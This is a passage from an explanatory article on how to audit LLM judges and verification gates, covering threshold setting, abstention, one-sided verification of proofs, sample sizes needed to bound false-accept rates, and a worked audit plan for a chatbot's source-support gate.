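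Judges that return a score showed the same pattern, but it could be corrected. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on wrong MATH-500 answers from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce.

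This happened because the larger model's answers tended to score higher, whether right or wrong. Suppose a gate has a cut-off of 0.80, and a new generator writes more fluently, so every draft scores 0.05 higher than before. The old cut-off now admits bad drafts that used to score between 0.75 and 0.80. Raising it to 0.85 restores the old acceptance rates for both good and bad drafts. Pass/fail tests and LLM judges that return only a verdict have no cut-off to adjust.

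Resetting the threshold this way is fairly easy because it uses good drafts, which are plentiful, but it does not prove that the gate is safe again. Iyengar compared only two generators from one family, and counted how many judges became more lenient without measuring how lenient they were. If the new generator makes a kind of mistake that the judge cannot detect, no threshold will separate those drafts from the good ones, so the team still has to measure f on the new generator's bad drafts.

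### Abstaining when the judge is unsure

A gate with two thresholds can release high-scoring answers, block low-scoring ones and send the rest to a person. This lowers both error rates but adds review work, which depends on the share of answers sent to a person.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets such thresholds with a statistical guarantee. Small LLM judges decided whether answers to general-knowledge questions were correct. The researchers used labelled examples to look for the loosest uncertainty threshold that kept the error rate among the judge's verdicts below a target, with 95% confidence. If the judge's uncertainty was above the threshold, it searched the web and tried again under a second threshold. If its uncertainty was still too high, it abstained.

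The average error rate met the target in all 32 combinations of generator, judge and question set. But at a target of 5%, no judge gave a verdict on more than 21% of the answers, and on the two hardest sets no judge gave one on more than 2%. Looser targets and web search increased this coverage considerably. At a target of 20%, web search raised one judge's coverage from 7% to 82%. Coverage usually fell when a stronger generator wrote the answers.

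A source-support gate could search more of the company's own documents in the same way. It should not search the web, because a web page can show that a claim is true without showing that the source supports it. The target also needs adjusting. Badshah and colleagues count wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances, but a safety gate should apply the calculation only to accepted answers.

Some guarantees of this kind hold only on average. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives a rule that, with 300 labelled questions and a target of 6.5%, lets through at most 18 wrong answers in the labelled set. The expected rate of wrong answers on new questions is at most 6.3%, but the threshold chosen from one particular labelled set could have a higher rate. With 18 errors in 300, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 9%.

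### Limiting one error and reducing the other

One-sided verification sets a firm limit on one kind of error, then reduces the other as far as possible. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI-written mathematical proofs in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. Valid proofs of hard problems are rare, and an expert reads everything that passes, so the researchers limited false rejects and tried to reject as many invalid proofs as they could.

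Their method uses two prompts. With the first, the judge searches the whole proof, and then smaller and smaller parts of it, for specific possible errors. With the second, it checks each possible error 16 times, deciding each time whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any one error receives. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that still passed when the gate could reject no more than 5% of the valid ones. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers chose because it could not reliably solve the problems itself.

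| Problems | 16 votes on the whole proof | Proposing and checking errors | The same, with a trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| First Proof (research level) | 64% | 42% | 38% |

On average, experts would have had 46% fewer invalid proofs to read than with voting, and 57% fewer with the trained checker. More votes on the whole proof would not have closed the gap, since going from 16 votes to 64 on the Putnam problems left the share of invalid proofs rejected at about 40%. The method uses many tokens, roughly 187,000 per Hard2Verify solution, but it also beat voting when both were allowed the same number of tokens.

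Nie, Ye and colleagues chose these thresholds on the test proofs themselves, which inflates every method's results. In a fairer check, they set the threshold on 100 other valid Putnam proofs. The gate rejected 2 of 50 valid proofs and 45 of 58 invalid ones, while voting rejected no proofs. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for checking whether a source supports an answer, but it would be easy to try. One prompt could list the details in the answer that may lack support, and another could compare each of them with the source.

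A safety gate needs the opposite limit, on false accepts. To set one, the team can score 299 bad drafts, take the highest score as the threshold and accept only drafts that score above it. If 1% of all bad drafts would score above some level, the chance that all 299 in the sample fall below it is 0.99^299, or about 5%. So with 95% confidence, the gate will accept no more than 1% of future bad drafts of the same kind. The team still won't know how many good drafts will pass, and it may be very few.

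One wrong label can ruin this procedure, because a good draft that scores 0.99 and is mislabelled as bad would set the threshold at 0.99. Labelling errors are common enough to matter. When Nie, Ye and colleagues reread the Hard2Verify solutions, they found that 5 of the 42 labelled valid were not. Under the original labels, a perfect judge would have failed a 5% limit on false rejects, because it would have rejected those 5 and the limit allows only 2.

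### How many bad items an audit needs

The number of bad items an audit needs depends on the false accept rate it has to rule out. If a judge wrongly accepts a fraction f of bad items, the chance of seeing no false accepts among n independent bad items is (1 − f)^n. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/f. So if an audit of 300 bad items finds no false accepts, we can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 1%.

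A test that allows no errors is hard to pass. A judge with a true rate of 0.5% would fail it 78% of the time. Allowing a few errors makes the test fairer to good judges but requires more items:

| False accepts allowed | Bad items needed for a 5% limit | Bad items needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The team has to choose a row before looking at the results. If it starts with 299 items, finds one false accept and then adds 174 more items hoping to pass, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Testing many candidates also weakens the result. A team that tests ten prompts on the same items and keeps any that passes needs about 530 items instead of 299, with no false accepts, to support the 1% limit.

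The items also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 bad items come from 30 documents, ten from each, and errors on items from the same document have a correlation of 0.2. Kohli's formula for judges also applies here, and it makes the 300 items equivalent to 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 107 independent ones. If the judge accepted none of the bad items, the upper limit on its false-accept rate would then be nearly 3%. Drawing one item from each of 300 documents avoids the problem.

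Most importantly, the bad items must be mistakes that the current generator makes. A team that measured the HumanEval tests on Vicuna's programs would have reported a false accept rate of 1.5%, but the rate for GPT-4o's programs is 31%. A larger sample of Vicuna's mistakes would have produced the same misleading figure. Invented errors and errors kept from an earlier audit have the same drawback.

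If 95% of the generator's drafts are sound, people have to read about 6,000 drafts to find 300 genuine mistakes. A team that can't read that many can label a random sample of released answers instead. If none of 299 sampled answers is bad, the team can be 95% confident that at most 1% of released answers are bad. This limit stops holding when the questions get harder, because precision depends on the base rate of sound drafts.

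### Certifying a limit on retries

A team might choose its number of attempts by plotting accuracy against the number of candidates and picking the best point. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, point out that separate 95% intervals do not account for this selection. The best of 64 points looks best partly by chance, so the team needs a confidence band that contains the whole curve at once.

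Sarkar and Baichoo reduce the cost of such a band by generating two independent sets of answers to every question in each round. The two results for a question differ only because the answers are random, so the calculation doesn't have to account for differences in difficulty between questions. The audit also stops generating long runs once it has settled the results for larger numbers of candidates. On 100 multiple-choice questions, it certified the curve for 1 to 64 candidates to within about 3 percentage points, using 79,133 answers that cost $1.91 to generate. A standard fixed design would have needed 192,000 answers, at a cost of $4.61.

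A better judge would have improved accuracy far more than extra candidates did. When the answer with the highest model confidence was chosen, going from one candidate to 64 raised accuracy only from 73.6% to 76.7%, even though at least one of the 64 was correct for 96.0% of the questions.

The method is less practical for a source-support gate. Software graded the multiple-choice answers, and so many were identical that it had to grade only 256 different ones. Open-ended answers are nearly all different, so an audit of the same size would need close to the 6,160 labels this one used before removing repeats. At four minutes each, 6,160 labels would take about 410 hours of human work. The band also applies only to the 100 questions tested. By Sarkar and Baichoo's formula, extending it to new questions would add about 20 points in each direction, and keeping that extra margin to 3 points would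 take about 4,000 questions. Most teams will do better to fix a small number of attempts in advance and test only that number.

### An audit plan for a source-support gate

Suppose a shop's chatbot uses the company's policies to answer questions, and about nine in ten of its first drafts are good. The team wants to accept at most 5% of bad drafts, and it wants fewer than 2% of released answers to contain an unsupported claim. It has settled its specification and chosen a judge that returns a score.

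| Test set | Size | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Random first drafts for tuning | 1,600, about 160 of them bad | Used to set the threshold |
| Random first drafts for testing | 1,600, at least 153 of them bad | At most 3 of the first 153 bad drafts accepted |
| Questions the documents do not answer | 300 | No unsupported answer released, even after retries |
| Minimal pairs made from the policies | 50 for each word tested | At most 1 altered claim accepted per word |
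| Sources without the supporting passage | 100 familiar claims, 100 unfamiliar | At most 1 accepted in each group |
| Answers released on the second attempt | 300 | At most 18 bad |

Labelling the 3,200 drafts takes the most time, about 430 hours if two people each spend four minutes on every draft. A team that can tolerate a limit of 10% needs only 76 bad drafts for the test, again with at most 3 accepted, which roughly halves the labelling. Drafts based on the same policy page should all go into either the tuning half or the test half, so that the test does not repeat the tuning items. Disputed drafts go into a separate group, and the team reports what share of them the gate releases.

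The team sets the threshold at the lowest score where the gate accepts no more than one of the bad tuning drafts. It aims to accept about 1% of bad drafts because a gate whose true rate is 1% passes the 5% test about 93% of the time, compared with only about 63% at a true rate of 2%. The team then checks how many good drafts the gate accepts. If the gate rejects too many good drafts, the team sends drafts that score just below the threshold to a person. Lowering the threshold after seeing the test results would require a new test set.

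The smaller sets test for weaknesses that a random sample may miss. If the gate fails only on "unless", the software can send every answer that relies on an "unless" clause to a person. If it still accepts familiar claims when the supporting passage is removed, the team needs a different judge or prompt, because raising the threshold would block unfamiliar good answers first. The questions that the documents do not answer also show whether the gate lets through a reply that admits they don't. If the gate ever chooses among several candidates, reading the 100 highest-scoring drafts is also worthwhile.

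The gate initially allows at most two attempts. Before launch, the team runs the second attempt on logged questions without showing users the results. If one bad release again cancels out ten good ones, the second attempt is worthwhile if fewer than one in eleven of its releases is bad. Finding at most 18 bad answers among 300 of these releases supports that with 95% confidence. If the team finds more than 18, the gate should refuse after one attempt.

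After launch, the team labels 313 randomly chosen releases each month. If two or fewer are bad, the sample supports the 2% limit. If three or more are bad, the team turns off retries, sends doubtful answers to a person and repeats the main test.

A new generator, a new version of the judge, an edit to either prompt, or any training that used the judge's scores calls for the full test without waiting for the monthly sample. Changes to the documents may need less testing. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months, many of the pages had changed, but the old thresholds still met their targets. A quick check on about 600 new drafts, which should include around 60 bad ones, is probably enough if the gate accepts none of those 60 or so.

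The share of drafts the gate accepts is a useful warning sign because tracking it requires no labels. With 10,000 questions a week, chance will rarely move it by more than about one percentage point. A rise of four points could mean that the generator has improved or that it has begun to make mistakes the judge doesn't catch, and only people reading a sample of the newly released drafts can tell which.
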